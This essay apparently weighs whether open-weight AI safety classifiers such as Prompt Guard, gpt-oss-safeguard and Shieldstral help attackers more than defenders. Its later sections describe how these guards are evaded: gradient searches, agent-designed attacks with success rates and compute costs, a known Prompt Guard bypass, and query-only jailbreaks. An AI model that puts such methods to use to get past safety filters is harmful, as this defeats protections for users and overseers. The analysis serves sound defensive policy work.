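People who favour open systems often argue that outsiders will find flaws and help fix them. Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), showed that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. His argument uses a standard model of how software improves with testing. After t hours in which testers find and remove bugs, the chance that the next test finds a security failure is about

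K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Now hide the code, so that each bug is λ times harder to find. If this affects only the attacker, the chance falls to K/(λt). If the testers have also been working without the code, however, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and the chance is

K / (λ × t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as for an open system.

When a safety classifier is closed, the owner's testers have the weights and attackers do not, so the owner can hope for the lower figure, K/(λt). Publication gives attackers the weights but may also attract more testers. If it multiplies useful testing by m, the attacker's chance becomes K/(mt), so in this extension of Anderson's model publishing helps the defender only when m is greater than λ. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's paper, cites an estimate that λ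 is between 3 and 5 for mature software. It could be larger for a classifier, because gradients give so much information about which changes matter.

Anderson gives two reasons to think m could also be large. After one person has tested software until it seems reliable, someone else who tries it often finds new bugs quickly, and evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. A popular open guard could attract many such people, but an obscure one might get hardly any outside testing even though its weights are available to every attacker.

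The equality also depends on conditions that Anderson states: there are many bugs, they are independent, people find them at random, and developers fix them as soon as anyone finds them. Evading inputs probably aren't independent, since one weakness can produce a whole family of them. This could help defenders if one round of retraining removed the family, but it can also be disastrous. Anderson's example is the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which had existed for some 20 years with little outside scrutiny. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

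An attacker has the advantage when a system has very many rare bugs, even if both sides have equal access. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find roughly 1,000 bugs, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found the one that the attacker will use. People can phrase the same request in an enormous number of ways, so safety classifiers may well be in this position. If so, extra testers would help much less than the comparison of m with λ suggests, unless each fix covered many phrasings.

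#### Swire's two questions

Legal scholar Peter Swire asked when the slogan "no security through obscurity" is right and when "loose lips sink ships" is. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his 2004 article sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
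|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and badly when attackers can easily probe a defence and learn from each attempt. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) notes that he uses a variable, L, for the amount an attacker learns from each attack. L is low for a product that only refuses and higher for a service that returns category scores.

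How often an attacker can probe a classifier depends on who runs it. *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) records an exchange in which the security specialist Dave Aitel objected to Swire that attackers can run any program as often as they need to and never require more than one copy. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program is on someone else's system and attackers don't have continuous access. A closed service fits Swire's exception but a downloaded classifier doesn't, so publishing the weights creates the conditions in which Swire expects secrecy to fail.

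Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, when information can't be limited to the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them all to install a defence. The deployers of an open guard fit this description well. But Swire's open-source case also assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, which is doubtful here, so open guards seem to belong under information sharing. A company that guards only its own product is closer to the military case, because it knows who its defenders are and can change the classifier itself.

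#### Flaws that are harder to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from debates about software flaws. They write that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". Two of the factors they name are whether adequate defensive measures are possible and whether others would discover the same thing independently. They discuss research that people could misuse, whereas a classifier is a defence, but both factors also apply to classifiers.

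An adequate defence is harder to supply for a classifier than for most software. A programmer can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines without affecting anything else, but retraining a classifier also changes its output on other inputs, as the extra false alarms in Anthropic's experiment showed. Retraining also doesn't guarantee protection against a new variation of the same attack. Deployers may also be slow to install a good fix. Anderson notes that most network attacks when he was writing used flaws that already had a patch.

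Independent discovery favours publication. If attackers would find a weakness through the interface anyway, releasing the weights reveals little new and may let defenders find it first. Trager's 95% figure would be an extreme example. This argument applies less to weaknesses that someone could find only with gradients or a very large number of private attempts.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. Publishing a classifier's weights is a milder step than publishing a known flaw, since the attacker still has to find the weakness, but the result is some evidence that the harms of openness would come early.

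### Short-term pain and long-term robustness

Vasilios Mavroudis, the Alan Turing Institute scientist who commented on OpenAI's release, told Nolan that sharing how defences work may cause short-term pain, but he expects it to eventually produce defences that are robust and "pretty hard to circumvent".

For this to hold, people other than attackers must study the published guards and report what they find. Nolan suggests that they could, for example, adjust the weights so that a guard resists manipulation without becoming less accurate. Developers must then use the findings to build versions that resist new attacks as well as the reported ones, and deployers must install those versions. The guards must also improve faster than attackers learn from each new version.

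The second step is the most doubtful. Openness worked well in cryptography partly because designers could make a cipher whose security depended on a small key, and reviewers could then weed out the bad designs. Researchers on adversarial examples have also published their defences and attacked one another's for years. They became much better at recognising weak defences, but by 2019 they had few strong ones. More review may not produce a robust classifier if nobody yet knows how to build one.

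Mavroudis could still be right if "hard to circumvent" means that circumvention takes a lot of time and effort. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is reasonable when the times are so short, but a guard that took a skilled attacker three weeks to evade would be worth having even if the attacker always succeeded eventually. Developers could check for this kind of progress by giving equally skilled testers the weights of each new version and recording how long they take to evade it.

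## Why developers publish the weights despite the risk

Meta, OpenAI and Mistral publish safety classifiers, and all three write far more about how the weights help deployers than about how they help attackers. Meta gives the plainest warning in *Prompt-Guard-86M*, the model card (public description) for its first Prompt Guard classifier. Meta writes that the classifier "is not immune to adaptive attacks" and that, because the model is open, attackers may use known recipes to build inputs that mislead it.

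### Meta's warning

Meta still thinks Prompt Guard is usually worth running. Less motivated attackers use common tricks that the classifier detects easily, and its flags help a deployer notice repeat attackers. A successful input also has to get past both the classifier and the main model. In Meta's experience, the complicated prompts that defeat a main model's training tend to be easier for the classifier to spot.

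Meta gives no figures for these claims. The point about casual attackers holds whether or not the weights are public, because they never study the classifier. The point about two barriers is weaker when the main model is one of Meta's Llama models, because anyone can download that too. A skilled attacker could then look for an input that gets past both models before sending anything to the deployer.

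Meta advises deployers to fine-tune Prompt Guard on data from their own application and to add other protections. It recommends fine-tuning to improve accuracy. In Meta's tests, Prompt Guard caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same sources as its training data, but only 71.4% of instructions hidden in documents from a separate test. Meta doesn't present fine-tuning as a way to make the deployer's copy differ from the attacker's.

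Meta's 2025 *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* has a shorter warning. Meta says that adversaries may develop sophisticated attacks to get past the classifier, but it no longer connects this with the model being open, and it doesn't explain the change. Meta also changed how the model splits text, to resist attacks on that step, and it invites outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

Detection also improved. On a private benchmark, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the larger new model caught 97.5% of attacks and the original caught 21.2%. Meta credits a new training method. The benchmark included kinds of attack that were new to the models, but Meta doesn't say that anyone designed them to beat Prompt Guard 2, so the result is no reason to drop the earlier warning.

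### OpenAI's open version of Safety Reasoner

OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard a research preview and says it wants feedback from researchers and safety specialists. It recommends the model to deployers who face new kinds of harm or who have too few examples to train a classifier.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal classifier whose approach gpt-oss-safeguard shares, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out relevant content, which Safety Reasoner then reviews. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones. OpenAI often launches a model under a strict policy and adjusts the policy later. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total computing power.

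ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that builds free safety software, worked with OpenAI for months on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that anyone can now study "a moderation model currently used in some of the most consequential products". OpenAI claims only that the model shares an approach with Safety Reasoner, its own safeguard. OpenAI scored the two separately and got different results, so they are probably closely related models and not the same one. An attack practised on gpt-oss-safeguard would then still have to transfer to Safety Reasoner.

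#### What OpenAI's technical report says about attackers

In its technical report, OpenAI discusses one risk of openness, that someone might use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot. It advises against this, but still tested whether the models would refuse disallowed requests, including some that used known jailbreaks. It calls resistance to jailbreaks "less important" than in a chatbot because it recommends the models only for internal use. It also says that its earlier estimates of worst-case misuse of the gpt-oss models still apply because it added no biological or cybersecurity training data.

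The report does not discuss whether attackers could use the weights to find inputs that the classifier wrongly passes. The argument about internal use doesn't settle that question. Users don't chat with a safety classifier, but it checks what they write, so an attacker can still send it inputs.

One of OpenAI's tests is close to the missing one. A system message, which sets a model's rules, prohibited a certain phrase, and a user message tried to make the model say it anyway. The larger guard scored 72.8%, against 78.0% for its base model, and the smaller guard scored 51.2%, against 63.9%. OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why its guards tend to do worse on tests of this kind. A guard that obeys instructions in the text it is checking might ignore its policy. But the models were acting as chatbots in this test, so the scores don't show how often that would happen during classification.

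When Fortune asked about the release, OpenAI's representatives pointed to the announcement and technical report. Neither document addresses Krueger's concern that publication makes this classifier and similar ones easier to bypass.

### ROOST's argument for openness

ROOST argues that "Closed systems concentrate risk", whereas open tools can make people safer. It doesn't say which risk it means, but it may mean that when many products depend on one company's classifier, they all suffer if that company makes a mistake, changes its terms or shuts the service down. That is a fair point, but the risk is still concentrated when deployers run identical copies of an open guard.

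ROOST also praises gpt-oss-safeguard because it "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". This benefits deployers, since no supplier can take the classifier away or replace it with a version that works worse for their users. People who want to keep weights private cite the same permanence as a danger.

In *Open by Design*, written for ROOST, Bertucio argues that visible code alone doesn't give malicious actors what they need, because ROOST's tools detect, label and route content without revealing a platform's own signals or decision logic. This is a reasonable defence of that software, but it doesn't apply well to a classifier's weights, which contain much of the decision logic.

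In *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open*, Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, is more open about the difficulties. He says that attackers use AI to reverse-engineer defences and that "Static systems will not keep up." This applies to a downloaded guard that its deployer never updates.

ROOST is not a neutral judge of OpenAI's release, because it launched with $27 million from OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer*.

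### Mistral and its own product's guard

Shieldstral may be a bolder release than gpt-oss-safeguard. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that Mistral built it to screen its own fine-tuning data and to check inputs and outputs in its product Vibe. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to keep this kind of classifier private. If Vibe runs the published version, attackers can download the model that guards it, though they would still have to guess the questions and threshold Mistral uses.

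*Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's model card, lists obfuscated inputs among the things that can make the classifier less reliable. The card doesn't mention that attackers can practise on the weights, and Mistral doesn't discuss attackers' use of them in its launch announcement either. The table compares how the three companies treat the risk.

| Release | What the developer says about attacks | Does it link evasion to open weights? | What it does or advises |
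|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (2024) | Attackers may build inputs to mislead it | Yes | Fine-tuning and other layers of protection |
| Prompt Guard 2 (2025) | Adversaries may develop attacks to bypass it | No | Fine-tuning, changes to how it splits text, vulnerability reports |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | Reports jailbreak tests of the model as a chatbot | No | Internal use only, within several layers of protection |
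| Shieldstral (2026) | Obfuscated inputs can reduce reliability | No | Further work on long documents and more languages |

A developer may have considered evasion before release even if its documents omit it. But deployers can see only the documents, and of these four releases, only the first Prompt Guard has documents that mention that attackers can study the same model.

### Which benefits need the weights

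A company can help small deployers without publishing weights. OpenAI's Moderation API is free, and a company could also let deployers send their own policies to a classifier on its servers. Benefits that a closed service can't easily provide are stronger reasons to publish.

#### Privacy and cost

Rao points out that safety teams work with highly sensitive data, so it is important to keep that data in their own network. A closed service would require them to send it to another company. Ponak gives a similar reason for Mistral's release, saying that safety tools should be "sovereign", meaning that deployers run them where they choose and under their own policy. Outside developers at litert-community have since released *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a converted version that runs entirely on devices such as phones, so it can check a message without sending it anywhere.

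Running a classifier in-house can be expensive. Prompt Guard needs no graphics card, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* needs an H100, a costly data-centre chip. Rao also warns that small teams may not have engineers to respond when a complex system fails. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* suggests that ROOST could offer training, grants or technical support to organisations with few resources. Without such help, the deployers who most need a free classifier may struggle to run one.

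#### Local policies and languages

Deployers disagree about what to block. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious harm on a mental-health platform. To test whether the Shieldstral classifier can follow unfamiliar policies, its developers designed a second set of harm categories, separate from the one used in training. The classifier scored an F1 of 91.3% on this test. Language models wrote the test examples, however, so policies and content from real platforms may be harder.

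Someone also has to write the policy that the classifier applies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI therefore published ready-made policies for six kinds of risk to teenagers, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges, and invites developers to adapt and translate them. A closed service could accept such policies too, so they show the value of a flexible classifier more than the value of open weights.

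A better argument for publishing the weights is that other people can adapt the classifier to more languages. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 in eight languages, and Vietnamese wasn't one of them. MinhNghia's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi* is a version fine-tuned for Vietnamese, and it caught 98.8% of the malicious prompts in its test set. It had 43 downloads in a month. A large company might never have built it for so few users, but one person could because the weights were available.

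#### Outside scrutiny

Outsiders have used published weights to check developers' claims. Mistral, a competitor of OpenAI, ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on the ToxicChat test and got 79.8%, within 0.1 points of OpenAI's result. Mistral also tested guards from Google, Meta and NVIDIA on the same data, which helps deployers choose between them. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored only 51.0% on ToxicChat. Outsiders can also run public tests on a closed service, but its owner may change the model before anyone repeats them.

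These comparisons measure accuracy on existing test sets, so they don't show how well a guard resists someone trying to get past it.

OpenAI also lets deployers read gpt-oss-safeguard's full reasoning, which it says makes decisions easier to debug. An attacker practising on a private copy can read the same reasoning to learn why an attempt failed. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including policies the deployer never supplied, so it won't always be a good guide.

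### What the companies keep private

OpenAI has not published Safety Reasoner, and it says that its open policies for teenagers "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". An attacker trying to get past OpenAI's own protections therefore has a similar model and some related policies, but not Safety Reasoner itself, the full internal policies, or the small classifiers that decide what Safety Reasoner reviews.

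To download Meta's Prompt Guard from Hugging Face, people must share their contact details with Meta and accept a licence that forbids illegal uses and the creation of malicious code. These requirements do little to stop attackers. The licence also lets anyone who has the model pass it on with its terms included, so later recipients may never give Meta their details.

A developer could instead share the weights only with partners it has vetted. OpenAI did something like this before it released gpt-oss-safeguard publicly, when ROOST, Discord and the companies SafetyKit and Tomoro tested the model. If OpenAI had stopped there, it would have kept the weights from most attackers and still received some expert criticism, though only from people it had chosen.

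Vetting would work less well for helping small deployers. A three-person company that nobody at OpenAI has heard of would be among the last to get access, yet open release is meant to reach companies like it. Each new partner also raises the risk of a leak, and one leak would have the same effect as publication. Restricted sharing therefore suits a developer that mainly wants expert testing, but one that wants thousands of small companies to use its classifier would have to vet so many recipients that it would gain little secrecy.

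### Commercial motives

Nolan reports that some people question whether OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard partly to weaken Anthropic's advantage. Anthropic has attracted business customers in part because of its reputation for stronger safety controls. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32% of business use of large language models and OpenAI had 25%. A free tool that lets companies build similar controls around other models could help OpenAI win some of those customers.

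This is plausible, but Nolan gives no direct evidence that it drove the decision. The other developers also have something to gain. Under Meta's licence, anyone who distributes a product containing Prompt Guard must display "Built with Llama", and companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission. Mistral uses the Shieldstral announcement to promote Forge, its platform for training custom models.

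A developer that expects to profit from publishing the weights may be too quick to decide that the risk is small. Its commercial motive doesn't change how much the weights help attackers, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside the company.

Nolan quotes a different concern from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, "we risk institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". OpenAI lets deployers write their own policies, which addresses part of this objection. The model may still have its own leanings, and at a public event in December 2025 one team tested what the model judged to be "good" when given no policy.

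### Have the promised benefits appeared?

People are downloading open guards. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 monthly downloads about six weeks after its release. In August 2026, OpenAI's page for the larger model alone showed 5,595 monthly downloads. Chang and colleagues don't say whether their figure covers both sizes, so the two numbers can't show whether interest has fallen. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one deployer's servers may fetch the same model many times and other people may download it but never run it.

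A few signs of use are firmer. *Prompt Guard*, a page in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's guardrail software, lists both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 as supported models. Roblox, Zentropi, Musubi and the research institute Mila have contributed open safety models to the community that ROOST runs. Mistral trained Shieldstral on about 54 million examples, 45 million of them from public text datasets, so open sharing has helped at least one developer build a new guard. But that is evidence for publishing data, which a company could do while keeping its classifier private.

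Fixes prompted by outsiders are harder to find. Chang and colleagues describe the December event, where 75 people spent a day working with gpt-oss-safeguard and other open models. Some tried to jailbreak gpt-oss-safeguard, and others tested policies for humanitarian work in languages other than English. The organisers don't report any flaw that OpenAI later fixed, though OpenAI has promised to use feedback in later releases. Meta did make Prompt Guard 2 harder to attack, but in the model card it doesn't credit anyone outside the company with finding the weakness.

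Few deployers seem to have published their own versions either. Hugging Face listed five fine-tuned versions of the first Prompt Guard and seven of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. Companies have good reason to keep a fine-tuned guard private, so many more probably exist, but there is little public evidence that deployers follow Meta's advice to fine-tune.

Deployers have also been slow to upgrade. Meta tells developers to move to Prompt Guard 2, which can directly replace the original. In the month before early June 2026, more than a year after Prompt Guard 2 came out, the original was downloaded 897,744 times. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model had 147,935 downloads on Meta's page. If those downloads even roughly reflect use, many deployers are still running the version without Meta's later protections.

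## How much the weights add against the published classifier itself

Access to the weights should help attackers most when a deployer runs an open-weight safety classifier unchanged. Researchers report high success rates attacking safety classifiers both with and without the weights. But almost no one has tried both kinds of attack on the same classifier, which is the comparison needed to measure how much the weights add.

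### Why gradients make the search cheaper

Suppose an attacker can replace any one of 20 words in a blocked request with any of 50,000 others, which gives a million possible changes. An attacker who can only submit requests has to try them one at a time. An attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of all million at once. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents design attacks on language models, counts computing a gradient as about three times as much work as scoring the request once.

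The estimate is rough, though, because gradients are accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping one word for another is a big change. The attacker still has to test the most promising candidates. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic et al., 2024) calls the gradient "a rather weak signal" in the best-known attack of this kind. That attack makes 512 trials in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 in all, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025).

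An attacker learns very little from a yes-or-no verdict if the classifier blocks nearly everything. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, each verdict carries about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. Scores provide much more information. An attacker can estimate the gradient from them by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing their scores, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains. But this estimate requires many queries to someone else's system.

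In theory, the weights give attackers a large advantage. The size of that advantage in practice depends on how hard the classifier is to evade without them.

### Attacking OpenAI's open guard with its weights

*Claudini* reports a recent attack on an open guard, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as an autonomous agent, a library of 33 published attack methods and asked it to design a better one for this model. The agent wrote a program to search for inputs that evade the guard, then repeatedly revised it, testing each revision on a single harmful query.

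The researchers then tested the best programs on 40 other queries, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

| Attack method | Queries that passed, out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAO (earlier method) | 12 | 30% |
| MAC (earlier method) | 16 | 40% |
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 19 | 47.5% |
| Agent's first run | 30 | 75% |
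| Agent's second run | 32 | 80% |

An appendix to the paper gives 40% instead of 75% for the first run's method and doesn't explain the difference. The second run has no such discrepancy. The sample is small, so a result of 32 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 65% to 90%.

All five methods use the weights, so the rise from 47.5% to 80% measures how much the agent helped, not how much the weights did. It does mean that older tests probably understated what an attacker with the weights can do. An agent might improve attacks that don't use the weights just as much, but *Claudini* did not test this on the guard.

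"Success" here means only that the guard labelled a harmful query as allowed. There was no main model behind the guard, so nobody obtained a harmful answer.

The test also favoured the attacker because the attack took account of everything the guard read, including its instructions. If a deployer kept its policy private, the attacker would have to guess part of this. In a separate test on another model, the researchers fed in the numbers that stand for pieces of text, and they say some of these inputs might not survive conversion to ordinary text and back. They don't say whether this also applies to the inputs that got past gpt-oss-safeguard.

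The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse, partly because their methods need access to the target's gradients. This limits the risk to closed classifiers but not to gpt-oss-safeguard, because anyone can compute its gradients from the weights OpenAI published.

#### What the attack costs

*Claudini* gives the budget in operations and doesn't report how long an attack took. To convert it, assume that one graphics processor (GPU) sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of the advertised peak of an A100, a common data-centre chip. Then

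3 × 10¹⁷ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, each attack costs about $1.70. At an 80% success rate, the attacker uses about 63 minutes of GPU time for each query that passes, including failed attempts. The best earlier method would take 105 minutes.

The true figure could be well above or below 50 minutes. Software for such attacks may use the chip inefficiently, and at a tenth of the assumed speed an attack would take more than eight hours. The estimate may also be too high because of how the guard works. *Heads of Security* (2026), which reran one of the *Claudini* attacks on the general-purpose gpt-oss-20b, notes that the model uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 20 billion parameters (weights) at a time. If the *Claudini* budget counts all 20 billion, the attack needs only about a seventh of the computation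 and would take 7 or 8 minutes. One person could afford to run the attack even at the slowest of these speeds. Developing it wasn't expensive either, since each run of the agent used five A100s and a $200 subscription.

Larger models take much more compute to attack. For Llama-3.3-70B, a main model that uses all of its 70 billion parameters, *Heads of Security* raised the compute budget per attack to 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, so it could include only 20 examples. At the speed assumed above, each attack would take about 14 hours. Developers make guards small so that deployers can run them cheaply, but the small size also reduces the compute needed to attack them.

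Having the weights doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. *Heads of Security* tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. On gpt-oss-20b, the defence cut the success rate of a ready-made attack from 31% to 2% on one set of tests, but only from 55% to 48% on another. A version that an agent had tailored to the defence did better on both. These attacks targeted a main model rather than a guard, but the results suggest that a developer could make a published guard harder to evade, and that testing it with a ready-made attack would overstate the improvement.

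### The Prompt Guard flaw

In 2024, Robust Intelligence, a security company now part of Cisco, audited Meta's first Prompt Guard soon after its release. The auditors compared its published weights with those of the public Microsoft model Meta had built it from. They found that Meta's training had left some of the weights almost unchanged, which led them to a very simple way past the guard. Prompt Guard had caught all 450 of their attack prompts, but it missed 449 of them once the auditors used this method.

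The prompts were 433 injections and 17 jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*. The auditors told Meta about the flaw and suggested countermeasures. Meta was still working on a fix when SC Media published its story, and Cisco says Meta has since fixed the flaw.

This attack didn't use gradients or much compute. The auditors used the weights to decide where to look, and then needed only one idea. A budget in GPU hours doesn't measure this kind of help.

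Black-box testing would probably have found the flaw too. The method worked almost every time, so anyone who tried it once would have noticed. It was also simple, and researchers had been fooling text classifiers with simple alterations for years. A tester with a list of 200 such alterations could have tried them all in an afternoon using only the guard's verdicts. If so, the weights only saved the auditors a few hours.

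That is easier to say in hindsight. Meta had both sets of weights and could get as many verdicts as it wanted, yet it released the guard with the flaw. It may have tested other alterations and never thought of this one. The best way to settle the question would be to have testers who have never heard of the flaw query the original Prompt Guard, show only half of them the weights, and record how long each group takes to find the flaw.

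Meta changed the training method and how the model splits text in Prompt Guard 2. It may have done so in response to the audit, but the model card doesn't say so. The case still somewhat supports publication, because outsiders found a serious flaw and the developer repaired it. But attackers could read about the flaw as soon as the auditors announced it.

### Attacks made without the weights

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences had blocked nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. The researchers used four approaches:

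- gradients, which need the weights
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its successes and failures to write better attacks
- an automated search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts
- people, in a contest with $20,000 in prizes

They chose whichever approaches suited each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, RPO, which adds protective wording to the main model's prompt. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, so gradients weren't necessary to break RPO. But RPO isn't a classifier, and the two attacks didn't have equal budgets, because the researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend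 the other approaches, though they wrote this before *Claudini* improved the gradient methods.

#### Open and closed detectors

Four of the 12 defences were detectors, which are classifiers that look for prompt injections. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI have public weights, while Google's Model Armor is closed. Nasr and colleagues placed each detector in front of an AI agent doing office tasks, such as handling messages and calendars, and ran their automated search for up to 800 queries per task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, which is harder to achieve than a wrong verdict from the detector.

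The table gives the results for two of the four main models. The median number of queries covers only the attacks that succeeded.

| Detector | Weights | Success, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Median queries | Success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI | Open | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard | Open | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | Open | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
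| Model Armor | Closed | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |

With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the main model, the search got past Prompt Guard 94% of the time, so gradients could add at most 6 percentage points at the same budget. They could also save queries, but the median successful attack needed only 21. Against PIGuard, gradients could add up to 29 points. Some of PIGuard's resistance may come from blocking too much, since the agent completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a detector and only 39% with PIGuard.

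These results understate the value of the weights in one respect. The weights provide both the gradient and the detector's confidence score, and the search lacked only the first of these, since it received the score as well as the verdict after each attempt. An attacker without the weights would probably have done worse against a product that only refuses and shows no score.

Model Armor, the one closed detector, did better than Prompt Guard and worse than PIGuard. One closed detector is too few to generalize from, and Model Armor may differ from the others in many ways besides whether its weights are public.

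People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in the contest, which used Prompt Guard 2 as one of its defences, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 situations that both attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants could watch what the agent did, but they didn't have the weights and didn't know which defence, if any, they faced. However, many people tried each challenge, and the best single contestant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

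The contest can't show how much Prompt Guard 2 protected the agent. With Gemini-2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when the guard was on and 9.3% when it was off. The guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

#### Attacks that need only scores or verdicts

Hayase and colleagues attacked two safety classifiers with a search that used their scores but no gradients. After 320 queries, it got past Meta's open Llama Guard 59% or 87% of the time, depending on how large a change the attack could make. Against OpenAI's closed moderation service, the figures were 84% and 91%, even though the researchers had no similar classifier to practise on. The service is free up to a rate limit, so 320 queries may cost the attacker nothing.

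More recent attacks don't need scores. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, report an automated attack that uses only the yes-or-no verdict and gets past Anthropic's classifiers and the one that checks inputs to GPT-5. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that when the same attack was used on 25 harmful biology prompts with three Claude models, 92% to 100% of the altered prompts got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

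So an attacker can get past even strong classifiers without scores, gradients or weights. This weakens the claim that publishing a guard makes evasion possible, but publication may still make evasion much cheaper. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* attributes the ability to evade classifiers this way to a "well-resourced adversary", whereas the *Claudini* attack on gpt-oss-safeguard probably costs a few dollars per query. But the attacks have different targets, and Anthropic's classifiers may be much harder to evade than OpenAI's open guard, with or without the weights.

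### The nearest thing to a matched comparison

*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing attacks on the same guard with and without its weights. It studies systems in which one language model, the guard, checks another's answers. One version of the attack used the guard's gradients to choose what to try next, and the other chose at random, with no other difference between them. An attack succeeded if a harmful answer got through the whole system.

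They tested two guards, each with three main models and two existing jailbreak methods, which makes twelve pairs of results. Averaging their published success rates gives:

| | With gradients | Without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One guard (six pairs) | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| The other guard (six pairs) | 62.5% | 67.3% |
| Both guards (twelve pairs) | 65.4% | 64.4% |

Gradients gave the better result in six pairs and the worse result in five, with one tie. The largest difference in their favour was 95% with gradients and 73% without, and the largest in the other direction was 61% with gradients and 73% without. On average, gradients added only 1 percentage point.

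This is the best direct evidence that the weights add little, but it has serious gaps. The guards were general-purpose chat models instructed to judge answers, so they may have been easier to fool than a classifier trained for the job. The version without gradients could still see the guard's output probabilities, which a product that only refuses would hide. The results also don't show how many queries or how much computing each version used, so the version with gradients might have reached the same success rate in much less time.

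Gradients had a much bigger advantage in a different *Claudini* experiment. Before testing defended models, *Claudini* compared the 33 existing methods on an artificial task, making a chat model produce a random sequence of ten pieces of text. Each method had the same computing budget, and lower scores were better. The standard gradient attack scored 4.43 on average, and the best method without gradients scored 10.51. Some gradient methods were far worse than either, with the weakest scoring 17.77.

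The two results may both be right, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. An attacker who must produce ten exact pieces of random text has almost no room for error and, without gradients, little chance of finding a solution. A guard has only two possible verdicts, and many altered inputs may produce the wrong one. If the guard is easy to fool, even a crude search will find such an input. Gradients should therefore matter more as guards improve, making a strong classifier's weights more useful to attackers than a weak one's, though nobody seems to have tested this.

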